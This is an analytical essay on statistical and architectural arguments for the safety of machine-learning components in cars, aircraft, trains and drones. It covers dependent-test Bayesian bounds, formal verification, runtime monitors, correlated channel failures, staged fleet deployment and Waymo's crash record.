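The calculations so far assume that one success doesn't make the next more likely. In their 2022 papers, Salako and Zhao examine the case where an engineer believes this but isn't certain. Their model has two unknowns, the probability of failure and the probability that one failure follows another. If the probability of failure is higher after a failure than it is overall, failures cluster, and so do successes.

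The basic example sets a target of one failure in 10,000 demands and starts with 75% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000. The table adds a 1% chance that the tests are linked and shows the worst-case confidence in the target after a run of successes.

| Successes without a failure | No doubt about independence | 1% chance of linked tests | The same 1%, but the 75% is for fault-free software |
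|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 98% | 98% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 99% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 79% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% | 99% |

In the middle column, additional successes eventually eliminate confidence. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about ten times in a million demands. If it hasn't failed at all, the engineer has to look for another explanation. Under the least favourable prior, the only remaining explanation is that all the tests give the same result.

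The least favourable prior gives no credit for a failure probability far below one in 100,000, because the engineer never claimed one, though that might seem the sensible conclusion. The effect doesn't depend on this alone. In the earlier of the two papers, Salako and Zhao tried three complete, continuous priors for the failure probability, with between 60% and 83% confidence in the target, and added a 5% chance of clustering. Confidence still rose, peaked and fell towards zero in all three cases. A 5% chance that failures and successes tend to alternate made no visible difference.

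The last column shows that the collapse doesn't occur if the software has some chance of being fault-free, since fault-free software would also produce a million successes. A learned perception model has no such chance, so a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on its failure probability. For software that can't be fault-free and has had 100,000 successes, Salako and Zhao find that the failure probability is at most 0.000047 with 99% confidence if the tests are certainly independent. If there is about a third of one percent doubt about independence, the bound rises to 0.1.

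A few failures among mostly successful tests can help, because they rule out the possibility that every test gives the same result. With enough further successes, confidence can then climb towards certainty again. Very strong doubts can cancel this benefit, and each failure still makes the test considerably longer.

The calculation shows that, beyond some point, checking the tests themselves is more useful than running more of the same tests, though I wouldn't conclude that a team should stop at 50,000 demands. Salako and Zhao mention problems such as unrepresentatively easy inputs and faulty equipment that fails to report errors. A team can plant known failures among the test drives to see whether the equipment catches them, and compare the tests with recordings from the road to look for easy inputs.

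### Estimating errors cell by cell

A test on separate images records one result per image without examining the model's internal workings. Dong and colleagues use a four-step method that also examines how the model behaves on inputs close to each image.

1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same right answer.
2. Estimate from operating data how likely the next input is to fall into each cell.
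3. Try many random inputs in each cell and record the share that the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results.

The sum is Pai's formula for the failure probability, with cells in place of single inputs. In it, Dong and colleagues count a stable answer as a success only if it is right. A plain measure of robustness reflects only whether the model's answer stays the same when the input changes a little, so, as they point out, a classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust.

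They first tried the method on artificial data, where the model has to predict the class of a point in a unit square. In the main example, the closest points of different classes were about 0.004 apart. They divided the square into 250 × 250 cells, each 0.004 wide.

| Dataset | Cells | Error on the test set | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.0049 |
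| Sparse data | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0052 |

The estimates are lower than the test errors in every row, and nearly ten times lower for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the models' robustness. The gap would worry me in a safety case because, if the test points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes of its data, their error rate directly estimates the failure probability. A test error of 1.8% is then hard to reconcile with an estimate of 0.49%.

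The way the method treats cells with no labelled data may explain part of the gap. It takes the model's most common answer in such a cell as the right one, so if the model is wrong throughout the cell, the method records no errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where the model performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label inputs from those regions.

The paper's confidence bound for its main example also doesn't match its reported variance. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.004899 at 97.5% confidence, but its formula gives about 0.0088 with the reported variance of 0.000004. The reported bound fits only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, so anyone who reuses the method should recalculate the bound.

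Dividing the input space into cells produces far too many cells for real images. A handwritten digit in the common MNIST collection has 784 pixels, and dividing each pixel's range into only two parts already gives about 10²³⁶ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore make three compromises for images. They compress each image to a few numbers, 8 for the digits and 16 for small colour photographs, and estimate the operational profile from those. They examine only regions around images they already have. They check only a random sample of these regions, because each check takes about 0.4 seconds for a digit and 6.7 seconds for a photograph.

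Processing three million regions at 6.7 seconds each would take one computer about 230 days, which a large company could manage. Getting three million independent images to use as the centres of those regions is harder. A thousand altered copies of one street scene can't replace images of a thousand different streets, because they only show how the model handles noise in that one scene.

Dong and colleagues applied the method to two robots, one simulated and one real, at a modest scale. The simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. Its program compressed each camera image from 196,608 numbers to 8. The real wheeled robot had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. The researchers compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the model. For the underwater vehicle,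 adversarial training reduced the estimated failure probability. For the wheeled robot, it cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, a loss that robustness results alone would not have shown. The researchers warn that so large a loss may outweigh the gain in robustness.

A safety case would also have to defend the method's other assumptions. For example, the method treats all inputs within a cell as equally likely, although rain and glare don't alter pixels at random, and it treats the errors in the cell estimates as independent. I would therefore use it mainly to find images near which the model is fragile, and estimate the failure probability from whole drives or approaches.

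### What formal verification proves

Random trials can miss a rare error inside a cell. Formal verification can rule out such errors by proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated region, even if the region contains infinitely many inputs.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers trained 45 small networks to replace a very large table of advice. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Engineers can state precise requirements for such a network. One requirement is roughly that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise a strong right turn.

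In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to check ten properties of this kind. Each network has 300 internal units that are either active or inactive for a given input, and a unit's output changes linearly while it stays in one state. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. The tool avoids trying most of them by ruling out large groups at once. It proved some of the properties and found inputs that violated others. Some checks took many hours or ran out of time.

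Tools have since become much faster and settle most of the ACAS Xu questions in seconds. Some can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, though usually only for slight changes to one image at a time. Dong and colleagues note that the size of the model and the number of inputs still limit exact methods, and that the region a tool can prove safe is normally smaller than one of their cells.

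A proved property may also fail to hold on the aircraft, because the tool may contain a fault or may use exact arithmetic while the onboard computer rounds its numbers. Even a network that satisfies all ten properties could give bad advice in a situation that none of them describes.

The main difficulty in proving a perception model correct is that engineers have no definition of a pedestrian in pixel values. They can only state a substitute property, such as "the answer stays the same if no pixel of this image changes by more than 1%". If the model misses the pedestrian in the original image, a proof of this property shows that it will also miss her in every copy altered within that limit.

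Zhao and colleagues show how such proofs might still support a prior. They imagine that all inputs lie along a line and are equally likely. A tool has proved that the model's answer doesn't change within a stretch around each correctly classified example. If these stretches cover 99% of the line, and the right answer doesn't change within them either, the error probability is at most 1%. The engineer then states how confident they are in the tool and in the assumption about right answers, say 90%. Conservative Bayesian inference can use the result, an error probability of at most 1% with 90% confidence, as a prior.

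Covering the input space with checked regions works when the input is a single number but fails for images. Suppose a tool has proved that a model's answer for a 784-pixel image of a digit stays the same when each pixel changes by up to a tenth of its range, a generous allowance. The region covers at most a fifth of each pixel's range, or about one part in 10⁵⁴⁸ of all possible images, so even a million such regions cover almost none of the space. Real digits occupy only a tiny part of that space, which helps, but a newly written digit will usually differ from every digit already checked by more than the proof allows. The next image from a car's camera is even less likely to fall in a checked region.

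A team could count proofs of robustness as test results. An image would pass only if the model classifies it correctly and provably keeps its answer under slight noise. If 3,000 images drawn independently from the operational profile all pass, the team can claim with 95% confidence that at most one in a thousand new images would fail this stricter test. This is more informative than 3,000 ordinary passes because the proofs also cover noise that wasn't tested. But to claim a limit of one in a million, the team would still need about three million images, all of which pass.

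Formal verification is most useful for networks that, like those of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, receive a few measured quantities and have requirements that engineers can write down. In a fault tree, a proof can remove the event "the network gives forbidden advice although its inputs are correct", provided the team has dealt with rounding and faults in the verification tool. It doesn't remove the event "the inputs are wrong". If a camera model places the other aircraft on the right when it is on the left, the network may advise a turn towards it without violating any proven property, so the team still has to measure how often the camera model makes that mistake.

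## Adding a monitor or a second channel

A car whose camera model overlooks a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours can still have a much lower accident rate if something else on board detects the pedestrian and brakes. Designers can add a monitor, a simpler function that checks the learned component and overrides it when necessary. They can also add a second channel that does the same job with a different sensor or model. With either design, the safety case relies on this equation:

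rate of dangerous failures = rate of the model's dangerous errors × probability that the safeguard misses, given that the model has erred.

The condition at the end matters because models tend to err in unusual situations. A lidar that misses one pedestrian in a hundred overall might miss one in three of the pedestrians the camera misses in heavy snow.

### A simple checker over a complex function

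The best-known monitor design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. An advanced controller normally runs the machine. A small decision program monitors the machine's state and switches to a simple, thoroughly verified controller while that controller can still bring the machine back to a safe state. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes an adaptation of Simplex for a neural controller, in which the fallback performs less well but has high assurance.

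ASTM F3269, an industry standard practice first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, calls this approach run-time assurance. Other engineers call it a safety kernel, safety bag or emergency layer, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024).

A monitor is well suited to a drone that has a learned route planner and must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. The drone flies at 20 metres per second, the monitor takes a second to react, and turning back takes another 50 metres. The monitor must therefore trigger at least 70 metres from the boundary, plus a margin for wind and errors in the measured position. Engineers can write this rule in one line and check the code that applies it. The safety case then needs evidence about the wind, the position sensor and the monitor, but hardly any about the planner.

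Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory, that include such a monitor. They ask whether engineers can describe a set of permitted states that is both safe and large enough to be useful, in terms that are easier to assure than the model. They also ask whether the monitor can detect a departure from it and whether a recovery action can deal with it. Their templates use three types of guard:

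- An environment guard checks the conditions of use, for example with a photocell that shows when it is too dark to fly.
- A health guard looks for signs of trouble in the model, such as an answer that changes when the input changes slightly.
- A behaviour guard checks the output against fixed bounds, such as a lower speed limit in bad weather.

The guards use no machine learning, because they need more assurance than the model does and a learned guard might be impossible to verify.

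A monitor can also make a system less available. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which a monitor that warns on every input makes the network safe but useless. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) measures this loss of availability as well as the safety gained and the remaining hazard.

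False alarms can cause collisions more often than the original limit on dangerous failures allows. Suppose a monitor brakes the car without cause once in 50 hours, and one in 1,000 of these false alarms leads to a rear-end collision. That is 2 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, twenty times a limit of 10⁻⁶. The equation at the start of this section covers only missed errors, so a safety case has to add the harm from false alarms.

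### Channels and programs that fail together

When two channels look for the same obstacle and either can apply the brakes, the car fails to react only if both miss it. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that two detectors that each find 85% of vehicles would both miss about 2% of them, and that a majority vote of five sensors, each right 90% of the time, would be right 99.1% of the time. Both results assume that the errors are independent, and Bloomfield and colleagues require evidence for that independence or for a bound on the dependence.

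Such evidence is necessary because shared gaps are common. Suppose each of the five sensors misses 10% of objects, but half of those misses are of a kind of object absent from all five sensors' training data. All five miss these objects, so the majority vote is wrong for about 5% of objects, instead of the 0.9% expected if the sensors' misses were independent.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in a 1986 experiment with conventional programs. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and eight versions failed on two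 of those inputs.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain such results by differences in difficulty. If one channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, that demand is probably a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail on it too. A formula from Littlewood and Douglas Miller, which Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence*, also applies to a system and its monitor, expresses this as

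P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here p_A and p_B are the channels' average failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are their failure probabilities on a particular kind of demand. The covariance is positive when the same demands are hard for both channels. The next table shows the calculation for two cameras that miss obstacles only in fog.

| Conditions | Share of demands | Camera A misses | Camera B misses | Both miss |
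|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fog | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| **Overall** | | **0.1%** | **0.1%** | **0.01%** |

Multiplying the overall miss rates gives one in a million, but the true figure is one in 10,000, even though the cameras' misses are independent within the fog. The second camera is still worth having because it reduces misses tenfold.

A different kind of sensor can do much better. If camera B were replaced with a radar that worked in fog and missed only in some other 1% of conditions, the covariance would be slightly negative and the two sensors would never miss together. Designers should therefore look for channels that fail in different conditions, which may matter more than minimizing each channel's error rate.

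Learned models often fail on the same inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), by Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann, found that image-classification networks of different designs made errors on largely the same images, while the agreement between networks and people was little better than chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one public test, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Neither study tested models used in cars or aircraft, but together they suggest that a second network adds less protection than its own error rate implies.

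### Why testing the monitor takes so long

If a model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor misses one of those errors in a hundred, the system fails at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Both numbers look easy to support. A test of 30,000 hours without a dangerous error is enough to support the first at 95% confidence. The second requires the monitor to catch 99 errors out of 100, which seems modest.

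To support the second number with the same confidence, the team needs about 300 real model errors, and the monitor must catch all of them. The model makes one error every 10,000 hours, so collecting 300 takes 3 million hours. Testing the whole system against a limit of 10⁻⁶ would take just as long. It is the same test, because if the monitor catches every error in that time, the system runs without a failure.

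Dividing the target differently between the model and the monitor doesn't shorten the test. If λ is the model's hourly error rate and m is the share of errors the monitor may miss, the test requires about 3 ÷ m errors, and one occurs every 1 ÷ λ hours on average. The test therefore takes about 3 ÷ (λ × m) hours, and λ × m is fixed by the system's target.

| Model errs once in | Monitor may miss | Model errors needed | Hours to collect them |
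|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 million |
| 100,000 hours | 1 in 10 | 30 | 3 million |

The monitor makes the system safer, and a worse model with a good monitor may be cheaper to build than a nearly perfect one. But multiplying the model's error probability by the monitor's probability of missing an error reduces testing only if the team can justify the second probability without waiting for the model to err.

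### A monitor that may be perfect

One option is to make the monitor simple enough to be free of dangerous faults. Rushby argues that strict development supports a claim of perfection. This argument is of little use for a perception model, but it can work for a small program that checks a distance against a limit.

Littlewood and Rushby show how to use such a claim in a system with a complex channel A and a simple channel B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning it would fail on some demand if it ran long enough.

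1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability of a system failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Whether B is imperfect does not depend on which demand arrives. If A fails because the demand is hard, B is no more likely to be imperfect, so the two probabilities can be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

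The bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The same reasoning works with an hourly rate for A. If the model errs once in 10,000 hours and there is a 1% probability that the monitor is imperfect, the system's expected failure rate is at most 10⁻⁶ per hour. The team needs evidence for the 1%, but that evidence doesn't have to include 300 model errors.

This 1% is the probability that the monitor has a fault, which every vehicle would share and which might make the monitor miss all of the model's errors. If the monitor has no fault, it catches every error for the whole life of the fleet. This differs from a monitor that misses one error in a hundred, because some regulators might accept the average miss rate but not the possibility of a fault shared by the whole fleet.

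The idea came from Littlewood's work on Britain's Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor's primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It needed a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per demand. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. If the target for the two together were 10⁻⁷ per demand, an assessor using this bound would have to be 99.99% sure that the secondary system had no design faults.

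Formal proof, a precise specification and tests without failures can all support such confidence. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating record of earlier, similar systems. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the method to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may have faults but almost never fails.

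The multiplication holds only if p_A and p_B are known. An assessor has to estimate both, and one mistake can make both estimates wrong. For example, if the hazard analysis left out cyclists, both channels could meet their requirements and still be unsafe. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can allow for this by estimating three quantities. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that the two channels share a mistake that makes both fail on every demand. That possibility adds 10⁻⁴ to the system's failure probability, which can be far more than p_A × p_B.

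The claim of perfection must also cover the whole channel, including its sensors. Littlewood and Rushby note that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design. They give the example of a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by an algorithm that was poor at rejecting spikes in angle-of-attack data and had no diverse backup. A monitor that gets its list of pedestrians from a neural network therefore has almost no chance of being perfect, however simple its own code is.

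### Injected errors and separate tests

A team can also inject errors instead of waiting for them. For example, testers might delete a pedestrian from the model's output and check whether the monitor still stops the car. They could do this 300 times in a week on a test track, or in a simulator if they can show that it represents the monitor's sensors well enough.

The injected errors have to resemble the real ones. Suppose a monitor catches 99.9% of errors in clear air but only 80% in fog. If testers inject errors in proportion to driving time, and 1% of driving takes place in fog, they should expect about one miss in 300, so the monitor has a fair chance of passing the test without a miss. But if 90% of the model's real errors occur in fog, the monitor misses 18% of them, and the system fails at 18 times its limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

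The team can reduce this risk by studying the model's recorded errors and injecting new ones in the same conditions. Thirty real errors are far too few to show that a monitor misses only one error in a hundred, but they are probably enough to show a pattern, such as most errors happening in fog. The safety case should explain why the injected errors are at least as hard for the monitor to catch as the real ones.

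The team could also test the monitor in every situation that calls for braking, whether or not the model erred. Such situations are far more common than model errors, so collecting 300 may take only weeks. But this test measures the monitor's overall miss rate, while the equation uses its miss rate when the model has erred. To substitute the overall rate, the team has to argue that the monitor's misses are independent of the model's errors.

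Complete independence is seldom believable, but a limit on the dependence may be. If the team can justify that the monitor misses at most five times as often when the model has erred as it does overall, the monitor needs an overall miss rate of one in 500 instead of one in 100. Showing this takes 1,500 situations without a miss, which is still far less work than 3 million hours of driving. The safety case then depends heavily on the factor of five, so a reviewer should ask for the measurements behind it.

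### When training makes the monitor less useful

A monitor's miss rate also depends on which errors the model makes, and training changes those errors. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied this with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. A single neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used lidar to detect obstacles and brake. They measured the monitor's coverage, which is the share of crashes the network would have caused that the monitor prevented.

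They saved the network at several stages of training and ran each version without the monitor on the same set of trips. They then replayed the recorded actions with the monitor on, allowing it to brake only in the last two seconds before each crash. This showed whether the monitor could have prevented that crash. In an ordinary second run with the monitor on, an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car so that the dangerous situation never arose.

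The monitor sometimes became less effective as the network improved. Further training could even make the network's own driving safer but the car as a whole less safe. The next table uses invented numbers to show how both can happen.

| | Before training | Easy errors removed | Some new hard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million km without the monitor | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Crashes the monitor prevents | 90 | 0 | 5 |
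| Crashes with the monitor | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Coverage | 90% | 0% | 25% |

In the middle column, training has removed the errors that the monitor used to catch. A team that still assumed 90% coverage would predict one crash per million kilometres, but the car still has ten. In the last column, the network alone is five times safer than before training, but the car with the monitor crashes 50% more often.

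Terrosi and colleagues call the hope of estimating coverage once and then multiplying it by each new network's error rate "illusory", because every change to the network invalidates the estimate. Their car was primitive and its training stopped early, so the study shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is in real vehicles. The study also left out the harm that false alarms can do. They say this would be worse if, for example, a network learned bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that made the monitor brake hard.

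### Obstacle detection for freight trains

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculate how much redundancy could reduce dangerous failures on freight trains that run without staff on open lines at up to 120 km/h. A dangerous failure is a report of "no obstacle" when there is one, and the limit for such failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour. They justify this limit, which corresponds to SIL 3, on the grounds that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than one involving a passenger train.

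Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network, and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The full system has three such modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track.

The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that the train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day.

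| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels of a module miss | 0.04² | 0.0016 per demand |
| All three modules miss | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ per demand |
| Dangerous failures of the full system | 2 ÷ 24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

The resulting failure rate is about 1/300 of the limit. A single module would not meet the limit. By the same formula, it would fail dangerously 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, although the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵.

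The calculation raises a miss rate of 4% to the sixth power, so it depends almost entirely on six cameras failing independently. At two demands a day, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows about one missed obstacle in 830,000. If one obstacle in 10,000 is invisible to all six channels, perhaps because it is dark and lies in deep shadow, the system fails about 80 times as often as the limit allows. Showing by direct testing that the system meets the limit would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a miss, and one train would need more than 3,000 years to meet that many.

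Gleirscher and colleagues deal with severe weather separately. They expect at least one channel to recognise dense fog, snow or a sandstorm, because the images have no discernible shapes or look like white noise. The train then stops. This seems reasonable for the worst weather, but light fog that hides only distant obstacles would be harder to recognise and could still affect every camera.

They propose a statistical test of independence for the remaining errors. An algorithm finds the pixels that mattered most to each channel's answer, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its design.

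The test compares the pixels that two channels rely on, which doesn't show whether they miss the same obstacles. Two channels that work well should both rely on many of the pixels that show the obstacle, and two that rely on different pixels can still both miss an obstacle in poor light. Counting joint misses would be more direct. If each of the two channels in a module misses 4% of 10,000 obstacles, independence predicts about 16 joint misses, so 40 would be strong evidence against it. Even a count of 16 would be little evidence about how often all six channels miss the same obstacle, if that happens once in 100,000 times.

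The design also makes unnecessary stops more frequent, because a report from any one of the six channels stops the train. If each channel falsely reports an obstacle once every 1,000 hours, the train stops unnecessarily about once a week.

The current railway standard, EN 50129, would not accept the argument, because it credits redundancy only against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore turn to UL 4600, which they read as allowing for a trained network's remaining systematic errors. They also suggest adding radar and lidar to reduce the failure rate further. These would probably help the argument more than another pair of cameras, since they don't depend on visible light.

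### What a guard can detect

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make the general case for guards in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Traditional assurance requires engineers to understand the behaviour of critical components almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the learned parts as little as possible and surround them with simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered and highly assured. Their case is strong where the danger can be expressed in quantities a simple sensor can measure, as with the drone near its boundary.

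Many perception errors cannot be expressed that way. A checker may confirm that the planned path stays two metres away from every object on the car's internal map. If the camera model missed a pedestrian, she isn't on that map, and the checker approves a path straight through her. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a small change in the input can also cause a large and wrong change in the model's output, which a monitor may not detect if the new output is still within the permitted range.

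The guard therefore needs its own perception of the environment, which often also comes from a learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and look for ways to limit the trust placed in the guard's perception, such as diversity and narrower operating conditions. The National Academies warn that a detector meant to keep a system inside its operational domain will also make errors if it relies on machine learning.

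A monitor that shares the model's inputs can fail when the model does. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a learned monitor of this kind, which predicts how risky the model's output is. It could recognise conditions in which the model often fails. But if mud on the lens hides a pedestrian, neither the model nor the monitor can detect her, so a team should not multiply their error rates as if they were independent. An out-of-distribution detector that reads the model's internal features has a similar weakness, because those features may not capture what makes an input unusual.

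Carmakers are already combining the two approaches. In January 2026 NVIDIA presented driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which a learned model handles most of the driving and a conventional system runs beside it as a safeguard. The driver still has to supervise. A safety case for such a car would need to show how often the conventional system prevents an accident when the learned model errs, and whether the two get their information about other road users from the same cameras and networks.

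A lidar guard avoids some of these difficulties because it can detect a solid object ahead without identifying it. But it can't see the colour of a traffic light. Suppose a learned driving model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. In 70% of cases it is about to hit something solid, and in the other 30% it has misread a light or a sign. A lidar guard that misses one solid object in 1,000 then leaves

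10⁻⁴ × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous errors per hour.

A perfect lidar guard would barely change this number. To reduce it further, the designers need a safeguard for lights and signs, such as a map that marks them or a signal sent by the traffic light.

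## Using service data and handling model updates

Before release, it is hard to measure how often a guard misses an obstacle that the model has also missed, because the model rarely misses one. These errors accumulate in service. Waymo's driverless taxis drive millions of miles a week, so an event that a test team might wait years to see can occur within days. But a developer has to justify putting the cars on the road before it has this evidence. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, call this a cyclic dependency, because the uncertainty is too large to justify deployment but only deployment can resolve it.

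Any assessment made before release can also be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Suppose a team is 90% sure that its vehicle has a mishap on at most one mission in ten million, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in a hundred. Strigini (2025) adds up the two cases:

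0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³.

The probability of a mishap is ten thousand times what the team claims, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about that claim. Operating without mishaps quickly lowers this probability. A thousand missions without a mishap practically rule out a rate of one in a hundred. The worst remaining possibility is a rate of about one in a thousand, and the overall probability falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

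### Staged release

Developers usually start with a few vehicles and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast a fleet can grow this way. They ask how much further the fleet can operate with, say, a 95% chance of no mishap, and call this amount the "confidence horizon". They use this question instead of asking whether the accident rate is below a long-term limit, which could take hundreds of millions of miles to show.

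Let P be the team's prior confidence that the system can never cause a mishap, and q its chance of a mishap per trip if it can. After T trips without a mishap, the probability of another k × T trips without one is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T].

Because q is unknown, Bishop and colleagues follow conservative Bayesian inference and use the value of q that makes this probability lowest. The result then depends only on P and k, so the horizon is a fixed multiple of past operation.

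| Prior confidence that the system can't cause a mishap | Further operation with 95% confidence, as a multiple of past operation | Further calendar time if the fleet grows at a constant rate, as a multiple of past time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 72% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 93% | 10 | 2.3 |

The last column is lower because a growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the horizon is √(k + 1) − 1 times the time since production began. After five years without a mishap and with k = 5, the horizon is 7.2 years. Opening a second identical factory at that point would reduce it to 5.8 years.

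In one example of a test fleet, the team has 80% prior confidence and wants a 90% chance of no mishap at each step. This lets the fleet run for up to three times its past mishap-free operation (k = 3). One car runs for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If there are no mishaps, the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months and may run for another 39, which is 4.3 months with nine cars. Each step can carry a 10% chance of a mishap, so a regulator should consider the steps together. Over the whole programme, the chance of a mishap can't exceed the team's initial 20% doubt.

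Hardly anyone could be 80% confident that a learned driving system will never cause an accident. Bishop and colleagues instead use 80% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ accidents per kilometre, which has almost the same effect while the fleet is small. A hundred vehicle-months at 10,000 kilometres each total a million kilometres, over which a system with this rate has a 1% chance of an accident. That is small compared with the 10% chance the team accepts. For a larger fleet, the chance of an accident is no longer small by comparison, so the team needs better evidence about the rate.

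A single mishap reduces the calculated confidence to zero. This is reasonable in the first months, because a serious accident within 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car that should have fewer than one in 100 million. Later it becomes too strict, since even an acceptable fleet will eventually have accidents. Once there have been many accidents, ordinary statistics can estimate their rate. Bishop and colleagues say the period between these two stages still needs a method.

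They also require the vehicle and its use to stay the same, so a summer without a mishap is weak evidence about winter. They think the method suits a truck in a mine better than a car for public roads, whose developers change it every few weeks or months.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts in the last column follow from the crash reductions Waymo publishes.

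| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo's crashes and the number expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | About 183 and 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | About 80 and 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | About 3 and 58 |

Chance can't explain these differences. If Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, a standard 95% interval for the underlying number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the benchmark. The count could still rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report.

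The benchmark is less certain than the mileage. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the number of human injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. It can't yet adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. An independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller reduction for less severe crashes. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin.

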